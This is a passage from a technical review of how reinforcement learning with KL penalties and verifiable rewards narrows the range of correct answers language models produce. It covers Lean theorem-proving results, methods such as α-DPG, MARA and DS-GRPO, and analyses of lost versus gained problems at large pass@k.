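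A simpler way to use forward KL is to sample answers from the reference model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimizes forward KL to the filtered target with unlimited samples. With limited samples per problem, however, rare correct answers are often missing from the training set, and hard problems contribute few examples. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) adds that keeping high-scoring samples isn't enough to reproduce the KL optimum, because at a positive β that optimum also includes low-scoring answers with smaller weights.

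### A test on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a set of 10,000 solvable problems. They held out 200 of these problems for testing and sampled 256 proofs for each.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
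| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k directly | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Of the 200 test problems, GRPO without a KL penalty solved 11 fewer than the starting model within 256 attempts, even though it was much more reliable on a single attempt. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. α-DPG at α = 0.25 solved 15 more problems than GRPO and four more than the starting model.

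That gain of four problems is less certain than the difference from GRPO. Three problems became unsolvable at α = 0.25, so about seven must have become solvable, and a split of seven to three could easily be chance. Pass@256 also varied between neighboring settings, from 84.5% at α = 0.95 to 86.0% at 0.96 and 81.5% at 0.97.

The table only weakly supports blaming reverse KL for lost coverage. The GRPO run that lost 11 problems had no KL penalty. Adding a strong reverse KL penalty brought coverage back to 87.0%, within three problems of the best α-DPG result, with similar accuracy. At α = 0.9, α-DPG did about as well as GRPO with the bonus for unlikely proofs. Adjusting α is a convenient way to trade accuracy against coverage, but other methods reached nearly the same combinations of the two.

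The run with β = 0.1 was also very far from its theoretical optimum. The optimum would solve nearly every problem that the starting model ever solves, but the run's pass@1 was 60.7%. Either training stopped early, or what the model learned on the training problems carried over only partly to new ones. A theory of the optimum therefore can't by itself explain which proofs such a model loses.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated two possible reasons for α's effect. Different divergences may have different optima among the policies a model can represent, or they may lead training along different paths. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, that would show that the training path matters. They also note that their evidence comes mainly from one model and one task.

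### A model that cannot represent the target

Dymetman examines what happens when the model cannot reproduce the filtered target with any parameters. A model can easily memorize one correct answer by making each token in that answer near-certain. Keeping every correct answer in proportion is harder, because the model's probabilities must be coordinated across all the points where answers diverge. When β is small, accuracy outweighs variety, so training favors the memorized answer.

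In the illustration, a model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, as in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model is limited to *bigrams*, meaning each token depends only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it generates the third.

| β | Most likely sequences after training |
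|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% |

As β falls, the forward KL from the filtered target to this model rises to about 6.3, although another bigram model achieves about 1.0. A reverse KL penalty can thus leave forward KL very high. But the bigram model with the lowest forward KL is correct only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. Minimizing forward KL here preserves variety but gives up almost all the improvement in accuracy.

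The bigram limit explains only part of the collapse. A bigram model chooses the last token from the middle token alone, so if it is always correct, each middle token can follow only one first token. Such a model can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences and must lose the other six.

The further collapse from three sequences to one is avoidable. A bigram model could choose the first token at random and copy it twice, which would give 000, 111 and 222 and always be correct. A mixture of these three in their reference proportions is closer to the reference model than 000 alone, so it scores higher on the KL objective at every β than the solution training found.

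In another of Dymetman's tests, a model without the bigram limit could represent the filtered target, but gradient ascent still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. The order in which training removes errors and adjusts proportions evidently still matters when the model is flexible enough to represent the target.

### How equal rewards can still make a rare answer rarer

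A small calculation shows how the path of training can cause this loss. Suppose a problem has a common correct answer with probability 30%, a rare correct answer with probability 2%, and a wrong answer with probability 68%. Each answer has its own adjustable logit, the verifier is perfect, and training follows the exact average gradient of the score with no KL penalty.

| Accuracy | Rare answer in training | Rare answer at reference proportions |
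|---|---|---|
| 32% (start) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6.2% |

Both correct answers score 1, but the common one's logit initially rises 15 times as fast because on-policy updates scale with an answer's current probability. The rare answer's probability rises slightly while the wrong answer is losing most of its probability, but then it falls well below where it started. This happens even though the example has no limits on the model, no errors in the scores and no sampling noise.

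*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes such collapse to the average-score objective and proposes scaling by inverse probability to correct it. A KL penalty can also restore the reference proportions, as Dang and colleagues proved for one standard algorithm. But the strength of this correction is proportional to β, so at values small enough to reach the filtered target, restoring the proportions may take longer than developers are willing to train.

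### Whether the target itself is too narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective. The KL-regularized optimum preserves the reference model's probability ratio between equally scored answers. If the reference model strongly favors some of these answers over others, the trained model will too, which looks like collapse even when training has worked as specified.

Using a different strictly convex penalty doesn't change this, because the ratio of policy to reference probability at the optimum depends only on the score. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, using forward KL as a penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target. α-DPG at α = 0 does minimize forward KL to a fixed target, so results for it don't automatically apply to forward-KL penalties, or vice versa.

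Part of the disagreement with Kruszewski and colleagues is about what training should preserve. They treat the reference proportions as the variety worth keeping, while GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely. The filtered target meets the first standard but can fail the second, because correct answers that are rare under the reference model can stay rare.

The losses in Lean were different. A policy that always gives the same correct proof of a theorem solves it at every k, so a concentrated target can't make a problem unsolvable. It can explain why a model repeats one proof and neglects the alternatives, but the 11 lost problems must be explained by how training reaches its result and generalizes to new problems.

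In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for changing the penalty. They say that reverse KL speeds up the loss of earlier skills by narrowing the policy, and that dropping the penalty removes any safeguard against this loss. Their method, DPH-RL, divides the training problems into two groups. The model explores freely on one group, while a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty keeps it close to its initial behavior on the other. This penalty uses samples from the initial model as a kind of rehearsal. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k in experiments on mathematics and on writing database queries, and less forgetting on other tasks.

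These results suggest that rehearsing the reference model's answers helps. But *The Choice of Divergence* changes both the divergence and the problems to which it applies, so comparing it with ordinary training doesn't separate their effects. The Lean results also count against the claim that reverse KL accelerates the loss of coverage, since a strong reverse KL penalty preserved coverage much better than no penalty did. *SAGE* (2026) reviews work that removes, weakens or replaces the KL penalty, and reports that such changes can improve pass@k but often make training unstable, with lower pass@1 or models that exploit flaws in the reward.

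### Raising the scores of rare correct answers

If equal scores preserve an imbalance, unequal scores can remove it. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the score difference that makes two answers equally likely at the optimum:

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))

The paper's method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds this difference automatically. In each batch, it takes the answers that score above a threshold and uses the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold gets the anchor's score plus β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. If two correct answers both score 1 and have reference probabilities of 30% and 2%, then with β = 0.1 the rarer one's score rises to 1.27. In the KL formula, the bonus cancels the reference probability, so all these answers become equally likely.

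Their simplest test prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format. With ordinary KL regularization, all runs but one, across a range of β and random seeds, ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favored. With MARA, many runs learned the format while producing both numbers about equally often.

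This supports MARA as a remedy, but a concentrated target doesn't fully explain it. The KL optimum would keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would eliminate one of them only if the starting model almost never wrote it. Any run that settled on 2 would have moved against the target. The path of training probably contributed too.

In a second test, they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on user requests with a learned reward model and evaluated it on creative questions.

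| Method | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a difference larger than the noise, and only slightly larger. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that training had reduced.

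MARA was also tested on a model that proposes drug molecules, with success measured by the number of different high-scoring molecules found within a fixed budget. In four comparisons of five runs each, MARA found 4% to 12% more of these molecules than the standard method. It did about as well as the standard method on broader measures of structural difference. MARA seems to help a model find more good answers, but the evidence that those answers differ in substance is weaker.

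In theory, MARA has difficulty with long texts. A problem has far more clumsy correct solutions than natural ones, so a target that made them all equally likely would mostly produce clumsy ones. Training adjusts only the answers it samples, which probably keeps it far from that extreme. A more practical risk is that a rare wrong answer scores above the threshold, because MARA then raises its probability along with that of the correct answers. Where reward models are unreliable on rare responses, the bonus goes to the answers with the least reliable scores.

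### When the verifier rejects a correct answer

The case for filtering depends on the verifier accepting every correct answer. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Suppose an unusual correct answer has a reference probability of 2%, other correct answers total 48%, and wrong answers total 50%. The table shows what happens to the unusual answer under each verdict.

| | Accepted | Rejected by mistake |
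|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, β = 1 | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Reweighted, β = 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.49% |
| Reweighted, β = 0.1 | 4.0% | 0.0002% |
| Exact filtering | 4.0% | 0 |

At β = 0.1, it would take about 1.6 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rejected answer, so reweighting is hardly safer in practice than deletion. A larger β protects the answer but also leaves more wrong ones. At β = 0.5, the rejected half of the distribution keeps about 13% of the probability.

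A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose 2% of a model's correct solutions use an unusual method or notation. A verifier could accept 99% of all correct solutions while filtering out half of the unusual ones. Answer checkers that compare text are especially prone to such errors, because they may reject an equivalent answer written in an unexpected form.

Formal proof checkers are much more reliable, but the surrounding setup can still reject good work. In the Lean experiments, the reward depended only on the last code block in a response, so a valid proof followed by a faulty alternative scored 0. A proof too long to finish within the 1,024-token limit also received no credit.

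Some verifiers occasionally reject a correct answer that they usually accept, for example when a slow check runs out of time. Filtering then penalizes the answer less than KL reweighting does. If a proof fails 10% of its checks by chance, filtering fresh samples reduces its probability by 10% relative to proofs that always pass. The KL optimum uses the proof's average score, 0.9, and divides its relative probability by e^(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the KL optimum keeps only the answers with the highest acceptance rate, so it approaches the filtered target only if the verifier's verdicts are consistent.

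Neither α-DPG nor MARA protects a correct answer that the verifier rejects. α-DPG gives it a reward of −1, the same as any wrong answer, and MARA gives its bonus only to answers above the threshold. Developers can look for wrongly rejected answers by having a second verifier or a human expert check a sample of the rejects, especially those with unusual methods or formats.

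## Which correct solutions disappear in reasoning training

The 11 theorems that the model stopped proving after GRPO training in the Lean experiment fit a wider pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the starting models solved more when allowed many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" and notes that Yue and colleagues found it across algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that RLVR doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what it could already do.

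A fall in pass@k can't establish that by itself, because it is a net figure and can hide gains.

### Counting losses and gains

To count losses and gains separately, Wu and colleagues sampled the starting model and the trained model equally often on each question. A question is *preserved* if both models solve it at least once, *lost* if only the starting model does, *gained* if only the trained model does, and *never reached* if neither does. Most comparisons used between 1,024 and 8,192 samples per question, but the OLMo comparison used 256.

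| Trained model | Preserved | Lost | Gained | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |
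| OVR 7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 4 | 3 | 516 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. If training had changed nothing, a question that a model rarely solves would be as likely to count as a gain as a loss. Chance can't plausibly explain 163 losses against 36 gains, but it could explain the differences in the last three rows.

The raw counts also exaggerate the imbalance, because the starting models had solved most of the questions, so more could be lost than gained. The first version of ProRL lost 6.4% of the questions its starting model could solve and gained 4.3% of those it couldn't.

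Most of the gains from training were on preserved questions. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

To check the sampling results, Wu and colleagues compared the likelihoods that ProRL and its starting model assigned to solutions written by two other models. On questions ProRL had lost, it assigned these solutions a lower likelihood than its starting model did in every comparison. On the olympiad questions it had gained, it assigned them a higher likelihood, with perplexity falling from 1.41 to 1.28 on one model's solutions and from 1.65 to 1.38 on the other's. This suggests that the gains weren't just lucky samples, though it rests on a handful of questions. The evidence on losses is weaker because perplexity also rose on questions that neither model solved.

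The loss of correct solutions depends partly on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the MinervaMath benchmark, DAPO solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, and fine-tuning solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, DAPO solved 55.2%, fine-tuning 66.9%, and the starting model 63.2%. Fine-tuning kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. However, Dang and colleagues saw long fine-tuning reduce pass@k.

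### Why common correct answers gain most

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two biases in favor of correct answers that are already common. Suppose a model gives a common correct solution A 20% of the time, a rarer correct solution B 5% of the time, and a wrong answer 75% of the time.

The first is *selection bias*. The verifier can reward only the solutions that the model samples. With eight samples per group, A appears in 83% of groups and B in 34%. About 56% of groups contain A without B, and only 7% contain B without A. When B is missing, the update doesn't favor it, and B tends to lose probability as A gains.

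The second is *reinforcement bias*. Gai and colleagues prove that even if the verifier has labeled every correct solution, the KL-regularized optimum raises each one's probability by an amount proportional to its starting value. If total accuracy rises from 25% to 90%, A gains 52 percentage points and B gains 13. The name is slightly misleading, because both solutions become 3.6 times as likely and their ratio stays at 4 to 1. In their account, B becomes rarer relative to A only through selection bias.

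Without a KL penalty, the ratio does widen during training, as in the earlier example of two correct answers at 30% and 2%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the rate of change for two outcomes i and j with separately adjustable logits:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its *advantage*, meaning its score minus the policy's average score. A and B both score 1 and the average is 0.25, so both have an advantage of 0.75. A's term is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and B's is 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 4 at the start to 16 when accuracy reaches 90%, and to 51 when it reaches 99%.

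For two equally correct answers, this divergence is slower than the exponential rate the paper describes, because both advantages shrink toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%. In this example, the ratio eventually grows roughly with the square root of training time.

Real models share parameters across solutions, so an update on another correct solution could raise or lower the probability of B. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang and colleagues measured this effect on a set of mathematics problems. Solutions that used the same method strongly reinforced each other, while those that used different methods had little effect on each other or lowered each other's probability. Reinforcing the usual method therefore does little to make an unusual one more likely.

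### Too much training or too few samples

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to continued updates on problems that the model can already solve. If a problem has success probability p, pass@k increases with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, that rate is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Training usually draws eight samples per problem, so they argue that once a single sample succeeds, more training on that problem can no longer improve pass@256. Further updates only concentrate probability on the solutions the model prefers.

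One success in eight doesn't prove that p is 1/8. When Suqin Yuan and colleagues average over the values p might have, the expected benefit is 8.73 for a problem with no successes and 0.27 for a problem with one. The second figure is small but no longer negligible.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with no KL penalty. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a smaller model. On olympiad problems, losses rose from 22 to 61 between steps 30 and 300, and gains fell from 13 to 5.

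Training also made some new problems solvable. The starting model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the held-out problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, and after twenty passes it solved 38. By then it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve. Suqin Yuan and colleagues conclude that the net decline hides real progress, contrary to Yue and colleagues' interpretation.

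In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for such gains. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises the total to 17%. The researchers trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximizes the average score and can do so at the expense of a skill that few problems need.

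Wang and colleagues count solving such a problem as a new capability if the starting model fails all 128 attempts. But a model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and will almost certainly solve it within 8,192. Part of the dispute over whether training creates new abilities is therefore about how many attempts to allow the starting model.

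Zhou attributes the loss of correct solutions to small samples. A correct solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight. If all eight responses are wrong, GRPO gets no signal from the problem, while updates on other problems keep changing the shared weights. The model may so converge on a wrong answer before it has sampled the correct one often enough to reinforce it. Zhou predicts that losses will concentrate on "boundary" problems, which the starting model solves less than 10% of the time but has a fair chance of solving within 256 attempts.

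Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on olympiad-level problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. On boundary problems, Zhou reports a fall of 39 points and an average of 654 lost problems. However, the same paper gives an average of only 201 lost problems across all types, a total that should include the boundary problems. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the size of the boundary effect is uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

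The two explanations are compatible, and one of Zhou's own control runs supports the overtraining account. Stopping training at step 300 instead of step 1,000 gave the same pass@1 (25.0%) and a higher pass@256 (70.2% instead of 68.4%), so some of the later training reduced coverage without improving pass@1.

Huang and colleagues study a more severe failure, in which accuracy itself drops abruptly late in training. They observed it with GRPO, with two related algorithms, and with added KL or Jensen-Shannon penalties. Under the assumptions of their theory, training concentrates each problem's probability on a single strategy, defined as a group of solutions that respond alike to updates. They argue that good accuracy across a whole test set requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and that accuracy collapses because training eventually leaves too few.

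They also prove that a fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty can't prevent concentration if one strategy outscores the rest by a large enough margin relative to β. A perfect verifier gives every correct solution the same score, but a method's average score depends on how often the model carries it out correctly. If one method works 90% of the time and another 85%, the KL formula at β = 0.01 reduces the second's frequency relative to the first by a factor of about 150. A valid but unusual method could therefore disappear because the model has practiced it less.

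The least certain step is the claim that losing strategies makes accuracy collapse, since a model with one reliable method for each problem would still be accurate. Huang and colleagues found that models of various sizes stay above the predicted minimum, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that falling below it causes a collapse. Yue and colleagues also describe an earlier stage, when accuracy on a single attempt is still improving.

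### Real solutions or lucky guesses

A starting model's success at large k may reflect lucky guesses rather than an ability worth keeping. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of producing the right one at least once in 256 attempts, and would almost always produce it in 8,192. Training makes final answers less varied, and in Wu and colleagues' tests of ProRL, their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A model that spreads its wrong answers over fewer values will also make fewer lucky guesses, and that drop appears in pass@k as lost coverage.

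Some of the reversals look like the result of guessing. On a puzzle about family relationships, where the answer is a single word such as "aunt", ProRL was right 84% of the time on the first attempt and solved 88% of the questions within 1,024 attempts. Its starting model was right only 14% of the time on the first attempt but solved 100% of the questions within 1,024, which it could have done largely by guessing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may accept a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. They also cite Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who count a response only if its reasoning is also correct and find larger benefits from training.

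Other losses are harder to dismiss. On a task that asks for the value of a number raised to a power, the starting model solved every question within 32 attempts. ProRL solved 90% within eight attempts and still only 90% after 1,024. Such a number is hard to guess, although differences in answer format may have contributed to the gap. The Lean losses are also real, because the software checks every step of a proof. The missing Countdown solutions that Zhou and Li tracked are real too, because a program can verify the whole expression.

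Suqin Yuan and colleagues tested whether sampling noise could explain the changes they saw. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the two models produce one correct solution between them, there is a 50% chance that it came from the later model. The chance that all the correct solutions came from the later model is about 3% for five solutions and below 1% for seven. The same probabilities apply to losses, where all the correct solutions came from the earlier model.

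| After 20 passes | Total | At least 2 successes | At least 5 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost problems | 152 | 91 | 32 |
| Gained problems | 38 | 17 | 3 |

For lost problems, the successes are the starting model's, and for gained problems, they are the trained model's. The 32 strong losses are good evidence that some success rates fell. The three strong gains are much weaker evidence that others rose, since a few such cases could occur by chance among 976 held-out problems. Suqin Yuan and colleagues also note that 68 problems stayed solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints. But a model with a constant 0.3% success rate on a problem would often fail all 256 attempts at first and then solve it at the next two checkpoints. The case for new abilities depends more on experiments that change the training than on these counts.

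Repeated success rules out a single lucky sample, but the model could still be using a shortcut that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Suqin Yuan and colleagues also accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct, which favors a model that gives several answers. A better test would be to have people or a strong model read the starting model's correct responses to lost problems and count how many use sound reasoning.

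### What the lost solutions have in common

The breakdown by benchmark for the first version of ProRL shows where the losses occurred.

| Benchmark | Subject | Solved by starting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 498 | 1 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 626 | 26 | 3 |
| SciBench | University science | 651 | 35 | 10 |
| MinervaMath | Quantitative science | 195 | 22 | 0 |
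| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 150 | 21 | 10 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 101 | 26 | 3 |

ProRL lost almost none of the solvable problems on MATH500, where its starting model was right on the first attempt 85% of the time. It lost 11% of them on MinervaMath, where the starting model was right on the first attempt 32% of the time. The largest proportional loss, 26%, was on factual questions. Training on reasoning may have made some rarely recalled facts harder to produce, although short factual answers are also easy to guess.

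In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the larger, 14-billion-parameter models retained about 99% of the problems their starting models could solve, compared with 93% or 94% for ProRL. Size may not be the reason, because the larger models also had different training and fewer samples per question.

The lost solutions were therefore mostly ones the starting model found only occasionally. The decoding settings made such solutions especially easy to lose. Wu and colleagues, Suqin Yuan and colleagues, and Zhou all sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. If the software applies temperature first and only two tokens are plausible, these settings remove the less likely token whenever its original probability is below about 15%. So a problem could count as lost even though the trained model still gives the start of a correct solution a substantial probability. Repeating the comparison without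 top-p truncation would show how many losses are of this kind.

These three studies counted solved problems rather than distinct solutions, so it is mostly unknown whether the lost solutions used unusual methods. The best evidence comes from Countdown, where training mainly suppressed particular opening moves. In ordinary mathematics, a lost solution could be an elegant alternative or a clumsy version of the standard method that occasionally worked.

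### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

The most direct remedy is to give a correct answer more credit when the model was unlikely to produce it, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) proposed. In the earlier Lean experiment, such a bonus recovered most of the coverage that GRPO had lost but slightly lowered pass@1.

Gai and colleagues change the treatment of wrong answers as well. Their method, DS-GRPO, adjusts the advantage of each response y as follows:

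- correct: subtract γ_p · log π(y)
- wrong: add γ_n · log π(y)

Log-probabilities are negative, so unlikely correct answers get a larger bonus and unlikely wrong answers get a larger penalty. With γ_p = 0.03, the setting used for Countdown, a correct solution that is a thousand times less likely than another gets a bonus that is 0.21 larger. As written, the bonus also favors long solutions, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response.

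On mathematics benchmarks, DS-GRPO improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. At 8,192 attempts, GRPO scored 3.8 points below the starting model, while DS-GRPO scored 1.6 points above it. Gai and colleagues also report that, in their own comparison, DS-GRPO beat the unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues at every k they tested. This conflicts somewhat with the good results for rewarding unlikely proofs in Lean.

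They also found that whether variety helps depends on the task. A general entropy bonus, which applies to both right and wrong answers, raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown problems, which had an average of 15.7 solutions. It lowered pass@8 by 6% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7 solutions, and by 9% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5. When a problem has only one correct solution, extra variety mostly produces errors.

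*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each score by the outcome's frequency in the group. If five of eight samples give solution A and one gives solution B, a score of 1 becomes 1.6 for each A and 8 for the B, so both solutions total 8. In a simulated grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO settled on one and the scaled version reached all four. The method needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same outcome. If the rule compares only final answers, two methods of solving a mathematics problem count as the same outcome, and the scaling doesn't protect the rarer one. The scaling also can't help a solution that never appears in the group.

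### Choosing which problems to train on

Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight samples had failed. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. There were no correct responses to reinforce, so the whole improvement came from lowering the probability of wrong ones. The model could already solve many of these problems if given more samples. Even when pass@256 on a problem is 99%, all eight samples fail 87% of the time.

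The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. It builds on a baseline that gives correct responses 0.3 times their normal weight.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | Pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Baseline, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
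| Baseline, stopped after 5 | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Boundary gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Boundary gating lowers pass@1 by one to two points and restores the starting model's coverage on both benchmarks, but hardly exceeds it. Stopping early recovers much of the coverage without added overhead. Each result comes from one training run.

Zhou's remedy samples the starting model eight times on each problem and trains normally if at least one sample is correct. If none is correct, as happens for about 70% of problems, it applies only a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting behavior on that problem. Averaged over three runs, it scored 29.0% on pass@1 and 73.0% on pass@256, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for GRPO.

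Oddly, training mainly on the hardest problems and skipping them both preserve coverage. But both methods give the model some signal on problems where every sample fails, while standard GRPO gives none. The experiments used different models, data and baselines, so the results don't show which method is better. Testing both on the same model would help show whether coverage losses come from training too much on solved problems or too little on unsolved ones.

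### Training on several successful paths

Another approach is to train the model on several strategies for each problem. Huang and colleagues use a second language model to list the strategies, then sample solutions with each one and add a regularizer that keeps any one strategy from dominating. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over other training methods. The largest gains may partly reflect the accuracy collapse described above, which those other methods eventually suffered.

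*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to preference training. Its models are agents that move through a grid world, solve rule-changing puzzles or shop on a simulated website. The method returns to an intermediate point in a successful run, gets alternative actions from a stronger model, and plays each one out to see whether it succeeds.

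The loss then sets target odds between the successful actions by raising their reference probabilities to a power α and rescaling them. At the default α = 0.5, a reference ratio of 80 to 20 becomes a target ratio of 67 to 33, which increases the rarer action's share without requiring the two to be equally common. Pairs of a successful and a failed action keep the ordinary DPO loss, so only failed actions are pushed down with no finite target.

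Ko and colleagues report that their method had the highest success rates and the widest coverage of successful strategies among the methods they compared, including DPO. Their models also recovered more often after an experimenter replaced one of the model's actions. Part of the benefit comes from the branching data, which raised the success rate of plain DPO by 8 points in the grid world and 16 points on the puzzles, though it had mixed effects on coverage in the grid world. Their coverage measure divides the number of distinct successful strategies by the total number of attempts, so it can rise just because the model succeeds more often.

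The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, and a 122-billion-parameter model supplied the alternatives for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The method can therefore teach the smaller model successful actions that it would rarely have found, but it protects only the alternatives that the larger model proposes.

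## What happens to minority viewpoints

Preference training scores opinions by how often raters choose them, so the majority's answer scores higher than the minority's even when both are legitimate. A verifier can establish that a proof the model no longer produces was valid, but no program can establish this for an opinion the model no longer gives.

### How a 60/40 split becomes a ranking

Suppose a question has two reasonable answers, A and B. The reference model gives each 50%, and 60% of raters prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. That gap accurately reflects the vote, but the objective is to maximize the average score, and moving probability from B to A always raises it. Without a regularizer, the optimum would give A 100%, even after a 51/49 vote.

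The table shows how much probability B gets under three regularizers.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 19% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% | 0 |

Chi-squared removes B when β is below about 0.20, because B's score then falls under the cutoff derived earlier. Reverse KL keeps B at any β, but at β = 0.1 an opinion held by 40% of raters appears in about one in 60 answers.

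All three regularizers seem to match the vote shares at β = 1 only because the vote was close. After a 90/10 vote, reverse KL at β = 1 gives the minority answer a probability of 10%, forward KL gives it 18%, and chi-squared gives it zero.

### What the pooled score loses

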